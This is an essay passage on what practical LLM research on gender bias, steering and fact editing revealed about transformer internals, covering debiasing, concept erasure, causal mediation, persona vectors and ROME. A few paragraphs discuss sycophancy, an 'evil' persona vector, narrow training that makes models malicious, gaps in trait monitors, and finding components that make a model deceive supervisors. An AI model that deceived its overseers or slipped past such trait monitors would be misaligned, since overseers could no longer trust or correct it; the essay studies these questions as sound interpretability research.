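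leogao, in *leogao's shortform*, gives similar advice from experience. Researchers who have developed good intuitions are most productive, on this account, when they forget about the eventual paper and run whatever experiments satisfy their curiosity until they are convinced that something is true. The advice is about how to work once a project exists. It doesn't show that curiosity picks better projects, and a beginner without those intuitions may get much less from following it.

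Newton and Darwin are also badly chosen evidence, because they are famous for having succeeded. People who followed their curiosity for thirty years and found nothing don't appear in such lists. To compare curiosity with planning, somebody would have to take all the projects begun in some year, sort them by whether the researchers had a use in mind, and count what each group had produced decades later. Nobody in the exchange had such a count. The essay's contrast between Jenner and Pasteur has the same defect, and so would a list of famous planned discoveries.

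One participant replied to the commenter that the vast majority of progress comes from small, deliberate improvements, so people who think they can reduce the danger that way should generally do so. That claim also came without figures. Another participant worried that curiosity had been the main force behind AI progress until recently and had got humanity into its present trouble. The commenter answered that the first few decades of AI research really were an attempt to understand thought, but that deep learning had put that attempt on hold in favour of easily measured scores, especially since researchers began relying on ever larger models. The commenter admitted that such explanations are easy to fit to the past.

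Given that answer, the argument from curiosity supports only the part of practical research where people notice something strange and follow it up. Practical researchers usually know what their work is for, and somebody who adjusts a model until it gains two points on a standard test is doing just what the commenter complains about. But people do follow up on oddities, even in very practical settings. The data scientist in the essay found the server delay while puzzling over an odd variation in daily sign-ups, and none of the planned tests had revealed it.

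Also, these discoveries may not become useful in time to reduce the risk from AI. If nobody can foresee how a discovery will be used, nobody can foresee when it will become useful either. Darwin didn't face this problem, but a deep truth about transformers that becomes useful in 2060 will be too late if AGI arrives in 2030. The delay doesn't matter if we want the knowledge for its own sake.

### Harms that already exist

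Some practical researchers would object to judging their work by what it teaches about future AI or its risks, just as we don't judge a vaccine by whether it helps against the next pandemic. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, or a hiring program marks down applicants because of their names. These errors hurt people now, and on this view preventing them is worthwhile even if the fix works only on this year's models and explains nothing about transformers.

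In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) use a review of published research to support a version of this view. They object to treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. They argue that this framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the field, and lead people who don't believe the predictions of catastrophe to oppose safety measures.

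To find out what safety researchers work on, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed papers, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and narrowed the search with terms for stages in a system's life, from design to removal. After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by working outwards through the literature from 11 influential papers. They then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow field. This left 383 papers, about 14% of the total.

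Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system that works well in the laboratory fail in use. The next largest groups covered poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control over what systems do, and agents that take dangerous actions while learning. Fewer papers dealt with inputs designed to fool a model, and fewer still with data that changes over time. The smallest group was "undesirable behaviour", which includes the papers that directly discuss existential risk.

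The choice of search words accounts for some of this ranking. Statisticians and engineers call a method "robust" if it tolerates noisy data, so a search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noise, although requiring a safety motive will have removed some. The search also missed much of the work on existential risk, because it excluded forums such as LessWrong and included preprints (papers that have not gone through peer review) only if they were found through the influential papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both gaps. But they will also have left out a lot of practical work by dropping papers about a single application. The counts show that there is a large peer-reviewed literature on present-day safety, but they don't reliably show how the whole field divides its effort.

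They are an even poorer guide to LLM research, because the search ended less than a year after ChatGPT came out and the technical papers cluster around learning agents, classifiers and attacks on neural networks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also find that some problems arise in both the near and the distant future, such as corrigibility, which is whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off. This fits their wish to treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation and medicine, where engineers learned to handle serious dangers while dealing with ordinary faults. They also say that existential risks still need study.

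The moral claim that present harms deserve research needs its own argument, because counting what researchers do cannot show what they ought to do. The claim is fairly strong, since hardly anyone on the other side says that a wrong medical answer doesn't matter. The two sides disagree about where additional time and money should go. One answer to the objection that companies would do this work anyway is that they fix the faults that drive customers away and leave others alone, such as errors in languages that few paying users speak. Where that is true, research on those remaining faults is both useful now and neglected.

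This defence of practical research holds even if no finding about today's transformers applies to later systems. But it does not show that practical research teaches us how transformers work. For example, a company can reduce harm by putting a filter in front of a chatbot without anyone learning what happens inside the model.

### Where the camps part

Much of the disagreement depends on what practical research has found inside models, and neither side says much about that. Herd says this research adds a little knowledge, but he gives no examples. He understated the gain if people working on bias, factual errors and running costs have found mechanisms that predict new cases, but he may have overstated it if they have mostly trained probes that do well on sentences like those in the training data.

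A sound finding may still not hold for later, larger or differently built models. Ruthenis could accept every mechanism anyone has found in an LLM and still expect AGI to run on different ones. Herd expects AGI to be developed from LLMs, but it could lack some parts of today's transformers, and his forecast doesn't cover which parts will remain. Nardo's argument depends less on findings holding for new models, since a library for reading activations can be useful on a new model even if every earlier result obtained with it is wrong there.

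People also disagree about what practical research displaces. An engineer paid to make chatbots cheaper would probably not be studying deception otherwise, so that work displaces little of the research critics want. Displacement is more likely when the work is done by a doctoral student who could do either, or funded by a charity that wants to reduce existential risk. Even then, redirecting the effort helps only if research aimed at future risks would teach more for the same money and time.

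## What work on bias and text control found

Some good examples of LLM research that taught people how models represent knowledge began with two practical problems. Language software repeated stereotypes about men and women, and developers struggled to control the topic and tone of what their models wrote. In both cases, people trying to fix the output ended up looking for the part of the network responsible for it.

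### A direction for gender

The work on bias started with word embeddings, which are simpler than transformers. A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. A transformer's first step is to look up a vector for each token in the same kind of table. Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and the difference between two vectors can capture a relationship between the words. For example, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen".

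In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular word2vec embedding, whose 300-dimensional vectors came from Google News articles. They found that the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They worried, for example, that if two computer science students' web pages differed only in the students' names, a search engine using such vectors might rank John's page above Mary's.

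To remove the bias, the researchers first had to locate it. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "Mary" and "John", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like "man" have several meanings, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. Ten random vectors showed no such pattern. The positions of occupations between "she" and "he" also agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was (a rank correlation of 0.51). An embedding that another algorithm had learned from web pages put the occupations in much the same order (0.81).

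The method removes the gender component from the vectors of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". It replaces each such vector *w* with *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*, where *g* is the gender direction, and rescales the result to length one. A further step adjusts pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word such as "babysit" is equally far from both. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she-he analogies to be stereotyped before the change and 6% afterwards. The embedding's female counterpart of "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. Because the method intervened on the embedding, it gives better evidence than a probe would.

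### What erasure leaves behind

The repair removed less bias than it seemed to. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that had been most biased before the repair and used an algorithm to sort their repaired vectors into two clusters, without any information about gender. The clusters matched the original bias of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% for the unrepaired vectors. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly identified the original bias of 88.9% of them, down from 98.3% before the repair, where chance would give 50%. A rival method, which tries to gather gender into one coordinate during training so that users can drop it, left even more bias detectable, with the classifier correct on 96.5% of words.

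Subtracting the gender direction leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect bias in "receptionist", which was closer to "softball" than to "football". They reported that the repair improved this example, but they did not measure the effect across the vocabulary. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. A hiring program could still learn to prefer men from words that only hint at gender.

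Later researchers therefore asked what it would take to prove that a concept was gone. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, introduces a method which guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess that ignores the vector. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The paper proves that the guarantee holds exactly when all classes, such as women and men, have the same average vector. For the standard (convex) ways of scoring errors, a linear classifier's average loss on the women's vectors cannot be lower than its loss at their average vector, and the same is true for the men. If the two averages are equal, the classifier therefore cannot do better than making the same prediction for everyone.

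LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, as measured by mean squared distance. The formula is *r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*), where *μ* is the average vector, *W* rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, *P* picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the group as a whole, as an invented example shows. Suppose we have equal numbers of female nurses, male nurses, female surgeons and male surgeons. One coordinate of each vector is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons. Another is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. Women and men both average zero on each coordinate, so no linear classifier can detect gender in the whole group. But among the nurses alone, the second coordinate gives gender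 perfectly. A non-linear classifier, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg trained, can detect gender for everyone by multiplying the two coordinates.

This may have happened in one of LEACE's own tests. The team erased gender from vectors that BERT, an early transformer, had produced for short biographies, then used the vectors to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified people in a given job fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the team refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. A plausible reason is that the vectors still held gender information within professions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes LEACE's global guarantee from a stricter condition that must hold within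 each group of the task.

Erasure also helps show which concepts a transformer uses, apart from any question of fairness. If a model gets worse at predicting text after a concept is erased, it was probably using that concept. In BERT, a probe reads a word's part of speech best in fairly early layers, but the model depends on it most in later ones. Erasing it from a single layer had only a mild effect on accuracy up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11.

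The team also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of larger models. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA, this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, worse than guessing from word frequencies alone (2.90). The older method also damaged information unrelated to grammar, so someone using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on grammar.

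### Following gender through GPT-2

Erasure acts on a whole layer or the whole network, but Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) wanted to know which individual neurons and attention heads carry gender bias from a prompt to a prediction. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, an expanded version of their conference paper from the same year, uses a method from medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. Mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest of the drug's effect. In a language model, changing the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and a neuron or head corresponds to the aspirin. Researchers can run the same sentence through a network as often as they like, whereas doctors can't see how the same patient would have done without the drug.

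Most of the experiments used GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in five sizes from 82 million to about 1.6 billion weights. For the neurons, the team combined 17 templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the ratio *y* of the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype to that of the one that fits it. For a nurse, this is *p*(he)/*p*(she), and an unbiased model would give 1. They then replaced "nurse" with "man" (or "doctor" with "woman") and compared the ratios:

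total effect = *y*(man) / *y*(nurse) − 1

In the paper's example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect was therefore about 93.

For the indirect effect, the prompt still says "nurse", but the researchers set one neuron to the value it takes when the prompt says "man":

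indirect effect = *y*(nurse, with the neuron's value from "man") / *y*(nurse) − 1

To measure the direct effect, the team did the reverse. They used the prompt with "man" and kept the neuron at its value from the prompt with "nurse". They averaged each effect over all the prompts.

In an invented example, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 8 when "nurse" becomes "man", so the total effect is 8/0.2 − 1 = 39. If patching one neuron raises the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. If changing the word while holding the neuron fixed gives a ratio of 7.9, the direct effect is 7.9/0.2 − 1 = 38.5, and the two effects add up to the total. Vig and colleagues found that this was approximately true for the attention heads they tested, although it isn't guaranteed in a non-linear network.

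The average total effect on these prompts was between 97 and 225 in the trained models and 0.12 in one with random weights, so the effect comes from training. But it includes more than stereotypes. A perfectly fair model with a ratio of 1 for "nurse" should still have a high ratio for "man", because a man is usually "he". If that ratio were 13, the model's total effect would be 12. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry this harmless fact rather than a stereotype. Removing bias requires separating the two, but the distinction matters much less for learning how a transformer moves gender from a noun to a pronoun.

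In the second-smallest version of GPT-2, patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching them all. More than half of those neurons were in the word vectors or the first layer. This is partly expected, because the team patched neurons at the position of the profession word, and giving that position the first-layer values of "man" is similar to typing "man".

The neurons also seemed to reinforce each other. When the team patched them one at a time, their indirect effects added up to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when it patched them together. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but some of it could come from measuring effects with ratios. Each component adds to a word's score, and softmax turns those additions into multiplications. If ten neurons act independently and each multiplies the ratio by 1.5, their separate effects are 0.5 each, or 5 in total. Together they multiply the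 ratio by about 58, for an effect of 57. The team reports that its results held up under other measures, one of which uses logarithms, so the use of ratios may not be the whole explanation.

The results for attention heads tell us more about how the model works. The team used sentences with two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The model should favour the continuation "was caring" if it takes "she" to be the nurse, and "was screaming" if it takes "she" to be the farmer. The researchers swapped "she" for "he" and patched each head's attention weights. Patching ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the six strongest were in layers 4 and 5. One head in layer 5 attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, another to the words just after that person, and a head in layer 4 attended to the other person.

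An earlier study had already linked the first of these heads to working out whom a pronoun refers to. GPT-2's bias therefore seems to pass at least partly through a head the model needs to read any sentence with a pronoun. This comes close to identifying a mechanism, and it suggests that switching the head off to reduce bias would also make the model worse at following ordinary text.

The main results for attention heads come from a set of sentences that excluded those with negative or weak effects. For this version of GPT-2, the filter kept 87 of 160 sentences. The average total effect was 0.25 on those 87 and 0.12 on all 160. The team also tested five other transformers. In two that predict the next word, as GPT-2 does, the effect was also concentrated in a few heads. In BERT, whether it was concentrated this way depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

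### From mediation analysis to activation patching

Measuring an indirect effect requires the same steps as activation patching. Vig and colleagues used "nurse" and "man" instead of the glass and pillow in the earlier example. They described their work as a first attempt to apply mediation analysis to language models, and took their definitions of direct and indirect effects from Judea Pearl. Joshi and colleagues later applied Pearl's ladder of evidence to interpretability.

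*Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024), a later study of bias, cites Vig and colleagues and applies mediation analysis to GLIP, a model that combines images and text. The researchers replaced "man" or "woman" with "person" in the text, or masked the pixels that showed a person, and measured how much of the change in bias passed through each part of the network.

The same kind of swap is now common in both practical and risk-directed research, and causal tracing of stored facts is closely related. The researchers who use it may not all have learned it from work on gender bias, since mediation analysis is much older than GPT-2 and others could have adapted it independently. But by 2020, researchers working on a present-day fault had clearly defined the swap and tested it on transformers. Someone looking for the head that makes a model deceive its supervisors can use the same formula with a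 different ratio.

### From a sentiment neuron to steering

Work on controlling text also began with a discovery in a network that was not a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time and keeps a running summary, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network's only task was to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. The researchers wanted to know whether this would produce a good general representation of text, and they tested this partly by classifying reviews as positive or negative.

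The classifier did well with very few labelled examples. The researchers looked at which of the network's 4,096 units it was using and found that one tracked sentiment almost by itself. A simple cut-off on that unit classified 92.3% of a set of film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. The network had been trained without sentiment labels. It presumably learned to track sentiment because this helps predict what comes next.

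The team then fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At +1 it generated praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it generated mostly complaints, though some of the negative reviews still contained cheerful sentences. So the unit carries information about sentiment and also influences the text. Defenders of curiosity-driven research have this sort of discovery in mind, since the researchers found the unit by looking into why a classifier did so well.

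Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted to control GPT-2 without retraining it. They added a small model that scores how far a text has some attribute *a*. For a topic, this could be just a list of words. For sentiment, it was a one-layer classifier that read GPT-2's activations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text *x* given the attribute is

*p*(*x*|*a*) ∝ *p*(*x*) *p*(*a*|*x*)

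so a good text is one that GPT-2 finds likely and that also scores well on the attribute.

Before each new token, the method runs GPT-2 forward, scores the text for the desired attribute, and calculates which small changes to GPT-2's stored activations would raise the score. These activations are the keys and values that attention heads use to draw on earlier tokens, so Dathathri and colleagues describe each change as a gradual reinterpretation of the past. After three to ten adjustments, GPT-2 predicts the token from the altered activations. When steered toward negative text after "The potato", GPT-2 produced a passage claiming that potatoes make people fat and ruin their immune systems. The team also ran the method in reverse to steer GPT-2 away from toxic language.

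This reveals less about GPT-2's own representations than the sentiment neuron did about the recurrent network. The method looks for any change that gets the right result from the classifier, and the team warns that, unrestrained, it quickly produces unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly accepts. To prevent this, they penalised changes that moved GPT-2 too far from its normal predictions. The experiment shows that small changes to activations can redirect a transformer's writing, but because the changes differ for each token, it does not identify one place where GPT-2 represents sentiment.

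A steering vector is simpler, because it is the same for every token. At some layer, the researcher replaces the residual stream's activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the vector and *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* pushes the other way. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar, but they removed a direction from a table of word vectors, whereas steering adds one while the model is running. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human ratings, traces the use of directions for personality traits back to word2vec and the finding that simple arithmetic on its vectors corresponds to human concepts.

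### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) apply this idea to a model's character. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the researchers prompted a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and compared the activations. The traits were "evil", sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Adding the "evil" vector made the model behave badly, and subtracting it reduced the bad behaviour.

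Training a model on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, which worries people who study future risks. The persona vectors also predicted these shifts, and steering could control them. *Where is the Mind?* suggests that the training moves the activations along a direction that gives access to malicious behaviour already stored in the weights, rather than teaching the model to be malicious. Successful steering alone cannot confirm this hypothesis, because pushing the activations along that direction would change the behaviour whether or not training had moved them the same way.

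Research on persona vectors addresses both practical problems and future risks. Sycophancy and hallucination already annoy customers, and a malicious personality matters more in a more powerful system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes uses that serve both purposes, such as monitoring a model's traits and flagging training examples likely to shift them, including some that text-based filters would miss.

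A vector that successfully steers a model may still not be the one the model uses. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a vector built specifically to point towards sycophancy with ready-made vectors from other researchers, who had a model play various roles and subtracted its activations as a normal assistant from its activations in each role. Some of the ready-made vectors, for critical roles, reduced sycophancy about as well as the targeted one. If vectors made in such different ways have similar effects, successful steering is weak evidence that any one of them is the model's own representation of sycophancy. The study also tests ten random vectors at the same strengths, which is a sensible check because a hard enough push in any direction can change what a model does.

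The labels on persona vectors need checking too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the vectors while a model learns to predict text. They changed most early on but kept changing to the end, and so did the kind of behaviour they brought out. For "evil", the researchers sorted the output into four types: cruelty for pleasure, harm as a means to an end, lashing out when challenged, and harm in the name of a moral ideal. The last two were rare. An engineer who uses the "evil" vector as an alarm might therefore miss a model that does harm in the name of a moral ideal.

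## What work on factual errors found about stored knowledge

A language model's knowledge goes out of date after its training ends, and its false statements are as fluent as its true ones. Retraining the whole model to correct one fact takes a lot of compute. Changing only that fact requires knowing which of the model's billions of weights to alter. Signs of an error in the activations might also help catch a false answer before a user reads it. These practical problems led researchers to ask how transformers store and retrieve facts.

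### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested the idea that each of these layers works as a memory. They write the layer as

FF(*x*) = *f*(*xK*ᵀ)*V*

where *x* is a token's vector. Each row of *K* is a "key", or pattern detector, and the row of *V* at the same position is the "value" that it adds to the output. (Attention heads have keys and values too, but those are different.) The function *f* turns negative matches into zero.

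Suppose a vector has only two numbers, the first high in text about France and the second high in text about capital cities. After "The capital of France is", *x* might be (2, 1). A key of (1, 1) for French capitals gives 2 + 1 = 3. A key of (0, 1) for capitals in general gives 1. A key of (−2, 1) for capitals outside France gives −4 + 1 = −3, which becomes 0. The output is three times the first key's value plus the second key's value. If the first value raises the score of "Paris" and the second slightly raises the scores of all city names, "Paris" gets the highest score.

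Geva and colleagues studied what real keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared. They found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to wording, and keys in the later layers mostly responded to topics.

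The evidence about values is thinner. The team multiplied each value by the model's output matrix to find its highest-scoring next token, then compared that with the token that actually followed the text that most activated the key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from random tokens, but more than 96% of the memories still had no match. This method also assumes that middle layers represent information in the same way as the last layer, which may be false.

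The layers rarely retrieved a single memory. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token differed from the top-scoring token of every individual memory. A fact is therefore not necessarily stored in a memory of its own.

This evidence is about as strong as a probe's. Geva and colleagues matched keys with texts, but they did not alter a memory to see whether the model's predictions changed. Similar texts also produce similar vectors, so even a randomly chosen direction may pick out texts with something in common. Most of the patterns were not facts, since a key that responds to text about television does not record who starred in which show.

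Researchers still disagree about how settled the key-value reading is. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence that feed-forward layers store facts strong, but includes later editing experiments in that evidence. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes the reading only as a widespread hypothesis, and *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, lists a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storage. *MemoryLLM* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that a key responds to a vector that already mixes in the context. Researchers therefore have to search a lot of text to find what activates the key, and the resulting label is still indirect.

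### Finding a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did alter the model. They adapted the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had applied to gender bias, and called their version causal tracing. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and they traced 1,000 factual statements.

Tracing a fact takes three kinds of run. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" as soon as the model has looked them up, so that the model can no longer tell which building the sentence is about. In the third, they add the noise again but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer. They repeat this for every token and layer and calculate

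indirect effect = *p*(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − *p*(Seattle, with noise)

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring it in the last layers near the end of the prompt also helped, as expected, since the model is about to make its prediction there. The effect at the subject's name was a new finding. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

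As a further check, the team restored the stream while keeping that token's feed-forward layers at their noisy values. Restoring it at the lowest layers then had little effect, so the benefit of doing so seems to depend on later feed-forward layers.

Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add facts about the subject when they process the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers copy this information to the end of the prompt. They also guessed that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, changing one of these layers should be enough to change a fact, and they built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test this.

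ROME treats the layer's second matrix, *W*, as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*. In Geva's account each neuron has its own key, but here the key is the whole pattern of neuron activations. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method goes through three steps:

1. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last token. The average is the key, *k*\*.
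2. It searches for an output vector, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the building stays a building.
3. It changes the matrix so that *k*\* now produces *v*\*:

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

*C* records which activations tend to be large together in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

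The edit can also affect other subjects whose keys are similar to the Space Needle's. If we ignore *C* and let the Space Needle's key, *k*\*, be (1, 0), the Space Needle's output changes by the full difference between the new value and the old one. The output for a subject with the key (0, 1) does not change, but the output for a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% of that difference, so the edit might also shift the output for a landmark with a similar key towards Paris. Including *C* reduces this problem because it gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text.

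On an older benchmark of 10,000 facts, ROME inserted 99.8% of them, but ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) managed 99.6%. That benchmark was also poor at detecting damage to related facts. The team therefore built a harder one, CounterFact, from false statements that the model had considered unlikely. They tested 7,500 edits on GPT-2 XL:

| Method | New answer beats old one | Same, after rephrasing | True answer still ahead for similar subjects |
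|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three measures, and it did about as well on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. When the team changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

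The vaccine shows that the change reached beyond the words of the edit, but also that the model makes up details to go with a new fact. The edits also work in only one direction, unlike changes to a database with one record per fact. Meng and colleagues report that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

Causal tracing is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than matching keys with texts. The editing results partly meet the highest grade of evidence, which requires a mechanism that predicts new cases. An edit to one middle layer carried over to new wordings and left similar subjects mostly unchanged, as the proposed mechanism implied it should. The edits also worked best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, which agreed with the average tracing results.

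### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

An average over 1,000 facts can hide a lot of variation, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the agreement one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Many seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Some traced to layers 1 to 3 and others to layers 16 to 20.

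The researchers then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 gains 0.81 of a possible 0.9, so it scores 90%. If a fact is stored where tracing finds it, edits there should score higher. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit scores was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

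The increase was tiny partly because there was little left to explain. The average edit scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, and the choice of layer left only 5.3% of the variance unexplained. But tracing explained only about a fiftieth of even that 5.3%. The high scores are also a problem for using editing as a test of storage, because an edit that works almost anywhere can't confirm that the fact was stored in the layer edited.

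Hase and colleagues tried to restore the link between tracing and editing success by changing the editing task. They erased facts, strengthened them, and reversed the effects of tracing. In the task closest to tracing, they gave the model a noisy subject and edited its weights until it produced the right answer. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in editing success. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, a second set of facts, and another way of locating them.

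Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. A successful edit to a layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This partly agrees with the guess by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could hold any fact, but it conflicts with using tracing to choose which layer to edit.

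An edit can succeed even if the account of storage behind it is wrong. An engineer who needs to correct an outdated answer can still judge ROME by its results on paraphrases and similar subjects, but a successful edit is not good evidence of where GPT-J stores the fact. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name, and edits at that token do work better on average than edits elsewhere. But the tracing results did not justify going from averages to individual facts, a step that Joshi and colleagues warn against in interpretability work generally.

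Recent results mostly support Hase and colleagues. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the sentence described the tower. For the Space Needle, it found layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with another. These are only a few examples, but a method that finds the same fact in different layers doesn't reliably show which layer to edit.

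*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports more mixed results for models that fill in masked words rather than writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed with tracing in both models, so a flaw specific to tracing doesn't explain Dream's weak correlation. The correlations compare layers rather than individual facts, so LLaDA's high correlation doesn't contradict what Hase and colleagues found.

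*Moir* (2026), which introduces a new editing method, still follows the older assumption by picking the seven consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. This may do no harm if an edit would work in most of the middle layers. Nearly all these experiments concern facts of the form "the Space Needle is in Seattle", and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that other kinds of learning may not follow the same pattern.

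### Signs of error in the activations

Editing helps only when somebody already knows that an answer is wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of errors while a model was answering. They tested two versions each of Mistral and Llama 3, with 7 or 8 billion weights, on ten sets of questions about trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and other subjects. The models wrote their answers freely, and the researchers trained linear probes to tell right answers from wrong ones.

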